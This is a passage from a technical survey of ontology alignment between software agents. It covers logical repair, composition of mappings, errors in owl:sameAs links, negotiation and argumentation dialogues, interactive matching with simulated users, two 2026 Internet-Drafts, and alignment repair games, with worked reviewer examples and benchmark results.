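A conflict set is still useful as a short list of correspondences that may be wrong. Somebody who sees c₁ and c₂ together with the axioms that make them clash knows what to ask. According to Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues, LogMap uses conflicts this way when a user is available, choosing which correspondences to ask about by patterns of similarity or by their part in making classes impossible to fill. On the conference ontologies, it presented 246 correspondences to a simulated user in 82 rounds. With perfect answers, its precision rose from 0.82 to 0.89 and its recall from 0.59 to 0.61. When 30% of the answers were wrong, precision ended slightly below 0.82. Someone who knows what the terms mean still has to judge the correspondences that logic helps select.

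Repair can also delete true correspondences even when the scores are sensible. *To Repair or Not to Repair* (Pesquita, Faria and colleagues, 2013) argues that automatic repair has removed correct correspondences from reference alignments in biomedicine. A program that then finds one of them loses points, although the correspondence is correct. Meilicke had argued in 2011 that incoherence always means some correspondence is incorrect. Meilicke also found in experiments that a program can make an alignment coherent without lowering its quality, and that taking incoherence into account improves precision.

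These positions conflict less than they appear to. Meilicke's experiments concern the quality of whole alignments, which can hold steady or improve when repair deletes more false correspondences than true ones. The claim that incoherence always involves an incorrect correspondence is stronger, and it depends on what counts as incorrect. Suppose B's author wrote Reviewer ⊑ CommitteeMember by mistake, and B's database lists all 120 reviewers. Both equivalences are then true of the people concerned, and B's axiom is wrong. A repair program that can only remove correspondences will delete one that a person would call correct. If a correct correspondence has to be true together with every axiom on both sides, as Meilicke's argument seems to require, then one of the two is incorrect by definition.

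The Conference track now scores systems against a repaired reference. OAEI's *Details for the crisp reference alignment evaluation for the Conference track* explains that the organisers chose this version because it is free of both kinds of violation. This could favour systems that repair their output, but the scores show little sign of a large effect. LogMap, ALIN and Matcha had the same F1 against the original reference and are within 0.02 of each other against the repaired one.

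The third and most serious objection is that a reasoner can only find conflicts between axioms, and many ontologies have few axioms. Suppose the axioms of two ontologies use only ⊑, ≡, ⊓ and ∃, with no disjointness or negation. They are all true in a world containing a single thing that belongs to every class and has every property in relation to itself. Every possible correspondence that states equivalence or inclusion is also true in that world, so any alignment made of such correspondences is coherent, even one that equates papers with people.

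Checking for conservativity violations can still find some errors when disjointness axioms are missing, because it doesn't need them. It detected the false conclusion about reviewers even after we dropped A's second axiom. But it needs B's axiom, and if neither ontology has any axioms, there is nothing to detect. Programs can add assumptions, for example that neighbouring classes are disjoint unless stated otherwise. For A's Reviewer and CommitteeMember, this assumption would be false for 80 people and would cause a false alarm.

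The 2025 results support the objection. LogMap's alignments had no consistency violations, yet 24% of its correspondences were wrong. The consistency check could not detect most of these errors. A conflict found by a reasoner is good evidence that something is wrong, but finding no conflict gives the agents little evidence that they mean the same thing. A request that visibly fails may still reveal a difference in meaning.

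### Chains of agents

Agents often send messages through an intermediary. Suppose a third agent, C, pays a small fee to each referee, and its class Referee contains everyone who wrote a review. A:Reviewer and C:Referee are equivalent, but A has no direct alignment with C, so it sends its list of 120 names through B. B forwards only the 80 that belong to its own Reviewer class. The other 40 people go unpaid, although both alignments are correct and B made no mistake.

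A program can try to calculate how A's and C's classes are related from the correspondences between A and B and between B and C. *Algebras of ontology alignment relations* (Euzenat, 2008) treats the relations as an algebra, with fixed rules for combining them. Some of the results for classes that have members are as follows.

| A's class compared with B's | B's class compared with C's | Possible relations of A's class to C's |
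|---|---|---|
| narrower | narrower | narrower |
| narrower | disjoint | disjoint |
| overlapping | narrower | narrower or overlapping |
| broader | narrower | any except disjoint |
| narrower | broader | any of the five |
| overlapping | overlapping | any of the five |

A:Reviewer is broader than B:Reviewer, which is narrower than C:Referee. From these two correspondences, a program can rule out only disjointness between A:Reviewer and C:Referee (fourth row), although the two are actually equivalent. Equivalence is the only relation that always leaves the relation it is combined with unchanged. Errors also accumulate as chains get longer. If each correspondence has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of three is entirely right 73% of the time and a chain of five 59% of the time.

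Whether a program can soundly combine correspondences depends on the semantics. Zimmermann and Euzenat prove that combining them is sound when all the ontologies share one domain, and also when functions map each ontology's domain into a global one. It is not sound in their version of bridge rules, because each alignment expresses a different agent's point of view. Agent B's rules determine how B translates agent A's things, and agent C's rules determine how C translates B's, but C's direct translation of A's things need not match the translation through B. This separation protects each agent from the others' contradictions, and it also prevents agents from reusing each other's alignments.

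Chains that form a loop can create conflicts that no pair of agents can see. Suppose there are three alignments, each with one correspondence:

A:Reviewer ≡ B:Reviewer

B:Reviewer ≡ C:Referee

C:Referee ≡ A:CommitteeMember

Each pair of agents could check its own alignment and find it coherent. But together, the alignments in the loop make A's reviewers equivalent to A's committee members, so A's external reviewers again have to be an empty class, this time without any axiom from B. Zimmermann and Euzenat use a loop of this shape to prove that checking each agent against its neighbours can miss a conflict in the whole network. In *Revision in networks of ontologies* (2015), Euzenat also shows that agents cannot revise such a network correctly by applying the usual methods to each ontology and each alignment separately.

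### When the combined rule is harder to state

Database mappings run into a further difficulty when the middle schema invents values. Fagin, Kolaitis and colleagues, in *Composing Schema Mappings*, start with a table Takes that links students' names to courses. A first mapping copies this table to Takes₁ and gives each student an ID number:

Takes(n, c) → Takes₁(n, c)

Takes(n, c) → ∃s Student(n, s)

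A second mapping uses the ID to enrol the student:

Student(n, s) ∧ Takes₁(n, c) → Enrollment(s, c)

If Alice takes maths and art and her ID is 1234, the last table has the rows (1234, maths) and (1234, art). Now suppose we want one rule that leads directly from the first table to the last. An obvious attempt is

Takes(n, c) → ∃s Enrollment(s, c)

but this would allow Alice one ID for maths and a different one for art, because the rule chooses s separately for each course. We could add a rule for students with two courses, which requires a single ID for both, then one for three courses, and so on. No finite list of such rules is enough. A finite list has a longest rule, which can tie only so many courses to one unknown ID, and a student who takes more courses than that escapes it.

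A different kind of formula solves the problem by putting the choice of ID before the choice of course:

∀n ∃s ∀c (Takes(n, c) → Enrollment(s, c))

This is still first-order logic, in which "for all" and "there is" apply only to things such as students and courses. Fagin and colleagues prove that for other pairs of mappings no first-order formula works. They therefore introduce rules that can also assert that a suitable function exists, which makes them second-order. In this form, the student rule is

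∃f ∀n ∀c (Takes(n, c) → Enrollment(f(n), c))

where f gives each student an ID. Any chain of ordinary mappings has an exact combined rule in this language, and it is the smallest language with that property. Simple queries remain manageable, because a program can compute their certain answers in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the data. Checking whether two given databases satisfy a second-order rule can be NP-complete, while the same check for first-order rules takes polynomial time. The difficulty arises only when the earlier mappings introduce unknown values. If they merely copy and rearrange data, ordinary rules are enough.

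Even the second-order rules can fail to express the combined mapping when the receiving databases have constraints of their own, such as a rule that a student may have only one ID. Arenas, Fagin and Nash show this in *Composition with Target Constraints* and introduce a more expressive kind of rule.

A can still send data to C through B, since B can store the IDs it invents and use the same one each time. The problem arises when someone wants to remove B and replace the two steps with one. A shortcut may also look right because it has only been tested with simple queries. Fagin and colleagues show that a proposed combined rule can give the correct certain answers to every simple query that matches rows, yet fail once queries can also require two values to differ. Whether the shortcut preserves meaning by the standard of effect therefore depends on which queries C will run.

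### Identity links on the web

The largest real chains consist of statements that two names refer to the same individual. OWL expresses this with the property owl:sameAs, which publishers use to connect their records about a person or a city with other publishers' records. If x is the same as y, whatever is true of x must be true of y, and if y is also the same as z, then x is the same as z.

Many publishers use owl:sameAs for relations weaker than identity. *When owl:sameAs isn't the Same* (Halpin, Hayes and colleagues, 2010) describes links between things that are very similar but not identical, between a thing and a representation of it, and between descriptions that are interchangeable in one context but not in another. If an owl:sameAs link connects Lee to Lee's web page, and the page was last edited on Tuesday, a reasoner can conclude that Lee was last edited on Tuesday. Researchers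 who checked samples of links by hand have estimated that from about 3% to about 20% are wrong.

Even the lower figure is a problem because the links combine. Suppose 1,000 names for a city are correctly linked to each other, and so are 1,000 names for a football club named after it. One wrong link between the two groups makes every name in the first equivalent to every name in the second, which adds a million false pairs. For *sameAs.cc*, Beek, Raad and colleagues (2018) collected more than 500 million links from the web and grouped the names they connected, directly or through chains. The largest group had 177,794 names, including names for Albert Einstein, various countries and the empty string.

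A reasoner would detect such a group if the data included axioms stating that no person is a country, but much of the data on the web has no such axioms. In *Detecting Erroneous Identity Links on the Web Using Network Metrics* (2018), Raad, Beek and colleagues use the pattern of links instead. Names for the same thing tend to have many links among them, so a lone link between two dense clusters is suspicious. Their method ranks links by how likely they are to be wrong, and it needs no axioms or descriptions. It can't detect an error that many publishers have copied, because the copies make the wrong link look well supported.

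## Negotiating and asking about terms

B could have avoided the mistake about the thank-you notes by asking A whether its class Reviewer includes people outside the programme committee. Researchers have designed procedures that let agents question each other about terms, argue over correspondences or consult a person.

Most of these procedures aim at agreement, which is different from correctness. Two agents agree on a correspondence if both are willing to use it, but it is correct only if the stated relation holds between the two classes. A and B behaved as if they had agreed that their Reviewer classes were equivalent, but the classes were not equivalent. Agents can also agree to drop a correct correspondence. Agreement is useful because both sides then translate in the same way, but it also ends the dispute that might have led somebody to check the correspondence.

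### Asking what a word means

*Ontology negotiation between intelligent information agents* (Bailin and Truszkowski, 2002) describes a protocol for agents that meet on the web without a common ontology. The protocol covers document searches, and each message is a list of keywords. For example, agent C, which pays referees, might send A a query containing the word "referee".

1. Interpret. A looks for "referee" in its own ontology and doesn't find it. It then looks up synonyms in WordNet, finds that its ontology contains one of them, "reviewer", and asks C to confirm this interpretation.
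2. Clarify. If A finds no synonym, or guesses wrongly, C can send synonyms from its own ontology, a narrower term, a slightly broader term or a formal definition. A may not know those words either, so this step can repeat.
3. Explain. When A returns documents, C looks for links between their keywords and its query. If C can't see why a document is relevant, it asks A to explain, and it can question any fact in the explanation.
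4. Adapt. Either agent can add what it has learned to its own ontology, such as a new term or a new distinction.

Bailin and Truszkowski tried the protocol on two scientific archives, one at NASA and one at the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA. They reported no success rate and wrote that the protocol still needed tests on larger and less familiar collections.

The protocol handles unknown words better than familiar words that the two agents use differently. If A sends B the word "reviewer", B finds it in its own ontology and has no reason to ask what A means. The explanation step would probably miss the error too. *Negotiation/argumentation techniques among agents complying to different ontologies* (Euzenat, Laera and colleagues, 2005) criticizes this step for considering only the documents a search has returned. If A checked the 80 people B had thanked, it would find that all of them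 were reviewers, but the 40 missing people would not be among the results.

When A adapts its ontology, a definition that C supplies may contradict one that A already has, and in a sufficiently expressive logic no program can always detect this. Bailin and Truszkowski avoided the problem by storing alternative meanings side by side. Euzenat and colleagues also object that adapting would gradually give the agents the same ontology, a union of everybody's terms. They prefer that each agent keep the ontology it was designed to reason with and record how its terms correspond to those of others.

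### Arguing over a correspondence

In the approach of Euzenat and colleagues, agents first ask a service for a ready-made alignment and argue only if it doesn't suit them both. Laera, Tamma and colleagues continued this research in *Reaching agreement over ontology alignments* (2006), as did Laera, Blacoe and colleagues in *Argumentation over Ontology Correspondences in MAS* (2007). The later paper concerns open systems, which agents can join or leave at any time.

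An argument is a pair ⟨H, h⟩, where H is a consistent set of premises, h is a conclusion that follows from them, and every premise in H is needed to reach h. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's premises. Euzenat and colleagues loosen this definition for correspondences. An argument can rest on the kinds of evidence that matching programs use, such as names, properties, neighbouring classes and members, and two arguments attack each other if they support incompatible correspondences.

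Let k be the false correspondence A:Reviewer ≡ B:Reviewer, and suppose the agents have compared their lists of reviewers. The argument could go as follows:

1. A asserts k, which commits it to defending k.
2. B challenges k. A plain question would only ask A for reasons, but a challenge also commits B to giving reasons against k.
3. A supports k with argument a₁, that the two names are identical.
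4. B contests k with argument a₂, that A's class has 40 members that B's class lacks.
5. A either retracts k or continues to defend it.

A's choice in the last step depends on its preferences. An argument defends itself against an attacker if the agent ranks it higher, so the same two arguments can have three outcomes:

| A's ranking of evidence | Argument A accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| members above names | a₂ | A retracts k |
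| names above members | a₁ | A keeps k |
| no ranking | neither | A has no acceptable argument for or against k |

Arguments can also defend one another. Suppose A replies that B's list is out of date (a₃). This attacks a₂'s premise that the list is complete. If B has no answer and no reason to rank a₂ above a₃, then a₃ defeats a₂ and k survives. To work out which arguments to accept, an agent starts with those that nobody attacks or that defend themselves. It then adds the arguments that these defend, and repeats this until there are none left to add.

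Euzenat and colleagues also list ready-made arguments for and against correspondences between OWL terms. B could not take argument a₂ directly from their list. Under the list, an agent can use the classes' members to argue against an equivalence only if the classes have no members in common, and these two share 80. B would have to contest a weaker claim that the equivalence implies, A:Reviewer ⊑ B:Reviewer, and the list does include an argument against that. The list is open to additions, so an argument like a₂ could easily be added.

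### Agreeing on something false

If both agents rank names above members, both will accept k even after B has presented its evidence. Euzenat and colleagues describe their dialogues as sound, meaning that an argument acceptable to one agent at the end is also acceptable to the other, but both agents may still be mistaken.

Their own example shows agents dropping a correspondence that is probably true. One ontology defines a micro-company as a company with at most five employees. The other defines an SME (a small or medium-sized enterprise) as a firm with at most ten associates. Suppose that companies are firms and every associate is an employee. A company with at most five employees then has at most five associates, so every micro-company is an SME. In the sample dialogue, one agent objects that the names are different and that the two classes have different structures, and the other agent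 retracts the correspondence. (The alignment printed with the dialogue reverses the relation between employees and associates, which would break the proof, but the dialogue still lists the proof as an argument.)

Agents with a shared bias may never argue. If A and B both judge correspondences by name, B has no objection when A asserts k. Suppose each agent wrongly accepts one in five false correspondences. If their errors are independent, both accept a false one 4% of the time. If they run the same program and make the same errors, both accept it 20% of the time, so B's agreement adds no protection. Whether B objects also depends on its strategy. Euzenat and colleagues distinguish "agreeable" agents, which accept a claim whenever they can, from "argumentative" ones, which challenge whenever they can. An agreeable B might accept k even if it had the evidence to contest it.

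### Revealing only part of an ontology

B's argument from members requires the agents to compare lists, but many conferences keep reviewers' names secret. Santos, Payne and colleagues point out in *Discovering Ontological Correspondences through Dialogue* that traditional matching techniques require full access to both ontologies, which their owners may not accept.

Payne and Tamma, in *Negotiating over Ontological Correspondences with Asymmetric and Incomplete Knowledge* (2014), designed a dialogue for agents that know little or nothing about each other's ontologies. Each agent begins with a private, incomplete set of correspondences. Some are ambiguous because they match the same term to several others. The agents find correspondences that both consider acceptable, then derive an unambiguous alignment.

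Suppose A and B each know two possible matches for A:Reviewer, and they accept any correspondence in which their average confidence is at least 0.6.

| Correspondence | A's confidence | B's confidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A:Reviewer ≡ B:Reviewer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| A:Reviewer ≡ B:CommitteeMember | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

Both correspondences pass, so the agents keep the one with the higher average. This gives them an unambiguous alignment without revealing any reviewer's name. But both correspondences are false, and the agents could not choose the true relation because neither agent had proposed it.

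Agents can be strategic about what they reveal. Payne (2016) describes agents that begin with a few terms and selectively share related concepts to find local similarities between their ontologies. Jimenez-Ruiz, Payne and colleagues, in *Limiting Logical Violations in Ontology Alignment Through Negotiation*, add repair to the dialogue, so an agent can reject a correspondence that would cause a logical violation or propose a weaker one. In their experiments, this reduced violations without making the alignments less effective.

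An agent may withhold the information that would disprove a correspondence, but sometimes a less sensitive fact is enough to disprove it. If A says only that it has 120 reviewers and B says that it has 80, and both lists are complete, their classes can't be equivalent. Equal numbers wouldn't prove that the classes are equivalent, since the lists could still contain different people.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Assisted Multi-Agent Dialogue for Ontology Alignment*, built a version of Payne and Tamma's dialogue in which a GPT model makes the choices. Each round has three moves:

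1. One agent picks a term from its own ontology.
2. The other retrieves terms with similar embeddings from its ontology. Its language model proposes the best match and some alternatives.
3. The agent that started the round retrieves terms of its own that resemble these proposals. Its language model then decides on the final pair, which need not include the term it picked at the start.

Neither agent has to disclose its whole ontology, and a person can follow how the agents reached each correspondence. On the contest's Anatomy task, the dialogue took almost two hours and about 3,770 calls to the model. Zhang, Dong and colleagues report a precision of 54.4%, a recall of 59.9% and an F1 of 66.6%. These figures can't all be right, because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and can't exceed both. Swapping the last two figures makes them fit the formula exactly. Either way, the result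 is below the identical-names baseline. Agent-OM did far better a year later, also with GPT models, so the low score probably reflects the design of this system more than a limit of language models.

### Negotiating a new meaning

Agents can also negotiate what a word will mean in their conversation, whatever it means in their own ontologies. *Meaning Negotiation as Inference* (Burato, Cristani and Viganò, 2011) treats this as a series of logical steps. Each agent has stubborn knowledge, the conditions it will never give up, and flexible knowledge, which it can change to reach a compromise. For example, an agent called Alice insists that a "vehicle" must have wheels, a means of steering and a means of propulsion, but she may begin by proposing a definition that fits only cars.

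An agent whose proposal is φₖ can reply to an offer in three ways:

- It can weaken its proposal to a φₖ₊₁ that φₖ implies, so that the definition covers more cases.
- It can change to a different proposal, where neither φₖ nor φₖ₊₁ implies the other.
- It can repeat its proposal once it has reached the limit of its stubborn knowledge.

The agents agree when an offer is equivalent to the receiver's current proposal, or lies between that proposal and a weaker one that the receiver would also accept.

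Suppose B first defines a reviewer as a committee member who has written a review, and A defines one as anyone who has written a review. If B's requirement of committee membership is flexible, B can drop it and accept A's definition. If the requirement is stubborn, A's offer is too general for B and the negotiation fails. Burato and colleagues call this a "call-away". They extend the method to larger groups by treating the negotiation as an auction, and they let a group settle for agreement among a chosen number of its members.

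A new definition does not change who is in B's existing class. B may agree that "reviewer" means anyone who has written a review, but if it answers A's next request by looking up its old Reviewer class, it will find the same 80 people.

The method also assumes that each agent has a function that translates the other's symbols into its own. Alice and Bob can therefore negotiate about "vehicle" only if they already understand each other's words for wheels and steering. Burato and colleagues do not specify how an agent should choose its next move.

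### Asking a person

A person who knows both ontologies can settle questions that the agents can't. The simulated user in the OAEI contest's interactive track gives wrong answers at random, at a rate that the organisers set. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues report these F1 scores for 2025, averaged over ten runs:

| Program and task | Original track | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
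|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN, Conference | 0.665 | 0.790 | 0.708 | 0.635 | 0.574 |
| LogMap, Conference | 0.686 | 0.723 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.680 |
| ALIN, Anatomy | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.909 | 0.887 | 0.865 |
| LogMap, Anatomy | 0.880 | 0.912 | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.873 |

When 30% of the answers ALIN received on Conference were wrong, only about 24% of the "yes" answers were right. This is because few of the pairs it asked about were correct matches. The reported figures imply that there were about 61 among the 523 pairs, or 12%.

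| | User says yes | User says no |
|---|---|---|
| 61 right pairs | 43 | 18 |
| 462 wrong pairs | 139 | 323 |

The user said yes to 182 pairs, and 43/182 is 0.24. The "no" answers were much more reliable, since 323 of 341, or 95%, were right. In general, if p is the share of right pairs among the questions and e is the user's error rate,

share of "yes" answers that are right = p(1 − e) / (p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e)

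More than half of the "yes" answers are right only if p, the share of proposed pairs that are correct, is greater than e, the error rate of the answers. On Anatomy, about 30% of the pairs ALIN asked about were correct, so with a 30% error rate, about half of the "yes" answers were right.

ALIN also builds on the answers it receives. When the user accepts a pair, ALIN discards conflicting pairs, adds pairs of related properties and reconsiders pairs of subclasses (da Silva, Revoredo and colleagues, 2025, *ALIN Results for OAEI 2025*). A wrong "yes" can therefore lead to further mistakes. LogMap uses the answers only to filter correspondences it has already found, and it asked about fewer than half as many pairs as ALIN on Conference. Its score rose less than ALIN's with a perfect user and fell less when the user made mistakes.

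The organisers also scored ALIN as if all the user's answers had been right, which measures how closely its alignment matched those answers. As the user's error rate on Conference rose from 0 to 30%, this score increased from 0.79 to 0.84, while the true F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.57.

The table understates how much ALIN gains from a perfect user, because ALIN also had help in the original track. There, da Silva and colleagues used ChatGPT in place of the expert, so the first column for ALIN shows its score with ChatGPT's answers. On Conference, ChatGPT was about as useful as a simulated user who gets 10% to 20% of answers wrong.

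Asking more people can help. If ALIN had put the same 523 pairs to two independent users who each answered wrongly 30% of the time, both would have said yes to about 30 right pairs and 42 wrong ones. Accepting only the pairs both users approved would have raised the share of right ones from 24% to 42%, but ALIN would have lost half of the right pairs. Real people's mistakes are less independent than simulated users' mistakes, so asking a second person would probably help less.

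### Two Internet-Drafts from 2026

Language models have revived the idea that agents could settle differences between their ontologies in conversation. Two groups have written proposals as Internet-Drafts, working documents that circulate through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and neither proposal is a standard.

Janz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Ontology Reconciliation*, published the current version of their draft in July, and it expires on 7 January 2027. It deals with systems that manage telecommunications networks. Janz and colleagues propose four steps:

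1. Each agent makes explicit the ontology that its data model implies.
2. The agents discuss their differences in ordinary language, using descriptions, examples and counterexamples, and can put questions to a human expert.
3. They generate a translator, a conventional program that converts data from one model to the other.
4. They test the translator by converting records to the other model and back, and checking that each record returns unchanged.

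The agents need a language model only for the conversation. The translator then handles everyday messages without one, which makes it cheaper to run and more predictable. If the translator fails on new data, the agents can return to the conversation.

The draft also covers concepts that one side lacks. If B has no class for external reviewers, the draft recommends that B add one and record the change. If B can't do this from the available descriptions, it should apply a fixed policy or ask a person. If an agent can't explain a concept to the other agent, the draft requires it to report the problem instead of inventing a correspondence. The draft also requires controls on what agents may disclose and to whom, and warns that an attacker could supply misleading descriptions.

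The round-trip test can miss wrong translations. A translator that turns A:Reviewer into B:Reviewer and back returns every record unchanged, so the test doesn't detect the false equivalence. It also misses a translator that swaps authors and reviewers in both directions. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that a correspondence can be faithful in form and still wrong for the system that uses it. To find the reviewer error, B would have to compare the translated list with its own records. The draft describes three possible uses in network management but reports no experiments, and it doesn't claim that agents could always succeed without human help.

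In *Ontology-based Semantic Interaction for Internet of Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that agents attach a short description of meaning to their messages. They updated their draft on 18 October 2026 and intend it to become a standard, but it is still an individual submission. In the April version, the description names an ontology and its version, the capability that the sender needs and the purpose of the request. It can also specify the meaning of an ambiguous term such as "LLM", which means a large language model in computer science and a Master of Laws degree in law.

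Before starting a task, the agents check whether they use compatible versions of the same ontology. If they don't, they look for an alignment, and if there is none, they reject the task or use a fallback. When several correspondences are possible, an agent should first follow its local policy, then prefer the correspondence with the highest confidence, and last consider the user's explicit choice. With this order, a local policy of matching identical names could keep the false equivalence between the Reviewer classes even after a user had rejected it.

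## Success in use as evidence of shared meaning

Agents can settle their terms before they start work, as both drafts propose. They can also start with an alignment that may be wrong and change it whenever an exchange fails. In the second approach, an agent treats success in use as evidence that its partner means the same thing. The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as success and on which cases come up. For example, the thank-you request succeeded by the measure B used.

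### Learning words from completed dialogues

In *An Interaction-Based Approach to Semantic Alignment* (2012), Atencia and Schorlemmer treat successful interaction as a condition for shared understanding. Most researchers assume the reverse, that agents must agree on meanings to interact successfully. In the paper's example, a customer's agent books travel through a travel agency's agent. Each agent has its own diagram of the messages it can send or receive at each point in the dialogue, and neither can see the other's diagram or ontology.

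1. The customer's agent opens with a request for "accommodation", a word the agency's agent doesn't know.
2. The agency's agent expects a request for either "flight" or "hotel" at this point, so it guesses between them.
3. The dialogue continues, and each agent guesses at unfamiliar words in the same way.
4. If both agents reach an end point in their diagrams and confirm it, the dialogue counts as a success, and each agent records its guesses.

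When the word comes up again, the agent favours guesses from successful dialogues. In one version, it picks an expected word w with probability

p(w) = s × f(w) + (1 − s)/n

Here f(w) is w's share of the recorded guesses that are possible now, n is the number of words the agent expects, and s is slightly below 1 so the agent occasionally tries something else. With s = 0.95 and two expected words, an agent that has only ever succeeded with "hotel" picks it 97.5% of the time.

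The dialogue provides evidence of shared meaning that the names do not. If the agency's agent guesses "flight", the two agents never reach an end point together. Three ontology matching programs failed to match "accommodation" with "hotel", and two of them matched "accommodation" with "account".

But a completed dialogue can also support a false equivalence. The alignment that Atencia and Schorlemmer derive for this example equates the customer's "signOut", which appears to carry a date, with the agency's "nights", which appears to carry a number. The two words occupy the same place in the dialogue, and the method ignores the values that messages carry. If a customer arriving on 10 June gave the 14th as the departure date, the agency could book 14 nights instead of four, and the dialogue would still end normally.

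Chocron and Schorlemmer, in *Attuning Ontology Alignments to Semantically Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Interactions* (2016), start from an alignment made by a matching program and also learn from failures. They define success more strictly, so that both agents must finish with the same outcome, such as a completed booking. When a dialogue fails, the agent lowers its confidence V in its last interpretation:

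V ← (1 − α)V − αC

C is the size of the punishment and α determines how fast the agent learns. For earlier interpretations, the agent replaces −C with its best confidence at the next step, so a guess gains support if the conversation makes sense afterwards. In the travel example, the matching program had wrongly paired "Single" with "RoundTrip" at a confidence of 0.19. With α = 0.3 and C = 1, the values used in the main experiments, one failure lowers this confidence to 0.7 × 0.19 − 0.3 = −0.17, and the agent tries "OneWay" next.

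Over 60 dialogues, agents that relied only on the given alignment succeeded 30% of the time, while agents that learned only from successes did so 92% of the time. Agents that simply combined the two methods succeeded 81% of the time, because they kept returning to the wrong pair. Adding a penalty for failures raised this to 96%.

### Learning from what the rules allow

An agent can also learn during a dialogue, without knowing its outcome. *Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2017) replaces the diagrams with rules about what may be said and when. In one example, a customer orders drinks in English from a waiter who speaks Italian. The rules include that a drink order must directly follow the question of what to drink, and that nobody may order both beer and wine.

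For each foreign word v₂, the waiter keeps a weight ω(v₂, v₁) for every word v₁ it might mean. After hearing v₂, the waiter updates the weights:

- ω ← ω + rω if the rules allow v₁ at this point
- ω ← ω − rω if they do not

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the waiter is choosing among birra (beer), vino (wine), acqua (water) and media (a pint), each with a weight of 0.25, and the customer says "beer" when asked what to drink. The rules allow any of the three drinks, but "media" may only follow a question about size. With r = 0.3, the value used in the experiments, the weight of each drink rises to 0.325 and the weight of "media" falls to 0.175. After rescaling, the weights are 0.28 for each drink and 0.15 for "media".

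A correct interpretation may seem to break a rule because an earlier one was wrong. If the waiter took "water" to mean vino, the correct reading of "beer" seems to break the rule against ordering both wine and beer. A second version of the method therefore checks which rule was broken and lowers the weights of both interpretations when either could be wrong.

Chocron and Schorlemmer tested both versions on randomly generated tasks with ten words. The table shows how many interactions the agents needed to reach an F1 of 0.8.

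| Rules per task | Simple version | Version that checks the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | not reached in 200 | 139 |
| 8 | 187 | 87 |
| 10 | 101 | 57 |
| 12 | 47 | 33 |

More rules make learning faster because they exclude more interpretations. The agents also had favourable conditions, since every word had exactly one counterpart and both agents' rules, once translated, allowed the same conversations.

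Even then, the rules of one task may not determine what every word means. In the drinks example, the words for a pint and a half pint appear in identical rules, so a waiter who swaps them never breaks a rule. Only the rule about ordering beer and wine together distinguishes wine from water. Chocron and Schorlemmer therefore give their agents a series of different tasks, and assume that new ones keep arriving until the rules have fixed the meaning of every word.

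### The Alignment Repair Game

These vocabularies are plain lists of words. *First experiments in cultural alignment repair (extended version)* (Euzenat, 2014) studies agents whose ontologies have subclasses and disjoint classes, and who repair random alignments by playing a game. The objects in their world differ in colour, shape and size. Suppose agent P sorts them by colour and then size, agent Q sorts them by size and then shape, and their alignment contains the false correspondence Q:Small ≡ P:Black.

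1. The experiment picks two agents and an object at random, say P, Q and a small black triangle.
2. P asks Q to classify the object. Q answers with Small, the most specific of its classes for this object that has a correspondence.
3. P translates the answer into its own class Black. P also classifies the triangle as black, so the round succeeds.
4. In a later round the object is a small white triangle. The translation is again Black, but P classifies the object as White, which is disjoint from Black. The round fails, and P changes the alignment.

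Euzenat compared three operators for changing the correspondence after a failure. *Delete* removes it. *Replace* keeps the half that the failure did not refute, P:Black ⊑ Q:Small. *Add* does the same and also links Q:Small to the class directly above Black, which here is the class of all objects.

The main experiment had four agents, four features and four ontologies of 15 classes each. The six alignments between the ontologies started with 54 correspondences in total, and the agents played 2,000 rounds. With *delete*, 98% of rounds succeeded, and none failed after about the first 400. But only six correspondences were left, one for each pair of ontologies, and each only equated the class of all objects in one ontology with the class of all objects in the other. The agents had stopped failing because their translations no longer gave any information about an object. *Add* had a lower success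 rate, 89%, but kept about 13 correspondences and had a better F1, 0.23 against 0.16.

### Success with wrong correspondences

Euzenat, in *Interaction-Based Ontology Alignment Repair with Expansion and Relaxation* (2017), repeated the experiment over 10,000 rounds and corrected the reference alignments, which had contained 70 of the 86 right correspondences. With *add*, the agents had no failures after at most 1,396 rounds. Yet the precision of their alignments was 0.80, so wrong correspondences had survived thousands of successful rounds. (Precision and recall here also take account of correspondences that follow logically from those in the alignment.)

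Euzenat explains this by shadowing, in which a specific correspondence prevents agents from testing a more general one. Suppose agent C, which pays referees, has a subclass OutsideReferee, and its alignment with A contains these two correspondences:

C:Referee ⊑ A:CommitteeMember (false)

C:OutsideReferee ⊑ A:ExternalReviewer (true)

Agents use the most specific correspondence that applies, so they use the true one when C describes an outside expert and the false one only for the remaining referees, who are committee members. No round can fail, but an agent that reasons from the alignment will wrongly conclude that every referee is on the committee.

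Euzenat also introduced three operators. *Addjoin* works like *add*, but moves up to the lowest class that contains the object. *Refine* works like *replace*, but keeps the correspondence for the subclasses of Q's class that do not contain the object, such as small squares. *Refadd* combines the two.

Two further changes affected how agents played the game. With expansion, an agent that deletes a correspondence and has no replacement tries a new random one, and it remembers those it has discarded. With relaxation, an agent uses the most specific correspondence 80% of the time and otherwise gives a more general answer, like someone who says "Latin music" instead of "bossa nova".

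| Operator and changes | Rounds that succeeded | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Delete* | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| *Add* | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| *Refadd* | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| *Refadd* with expansion | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Refadd* with relaxation | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| *Refadd* with both | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The success rates are all within three percentage points of each other, but recall ranges from 0.07 to 0.76. An observer who saw only the success rates would rank *delete* among the best. Expansion found more of the right correspondences but left more wrong ones hidden by others. Relaxation exposed these because the agents sometimes gave answers the game did not require. By comparison, the logical repair programs LogMap and Alcomo, which had no information about objects, reached precisions of 0.24 and 0.21.

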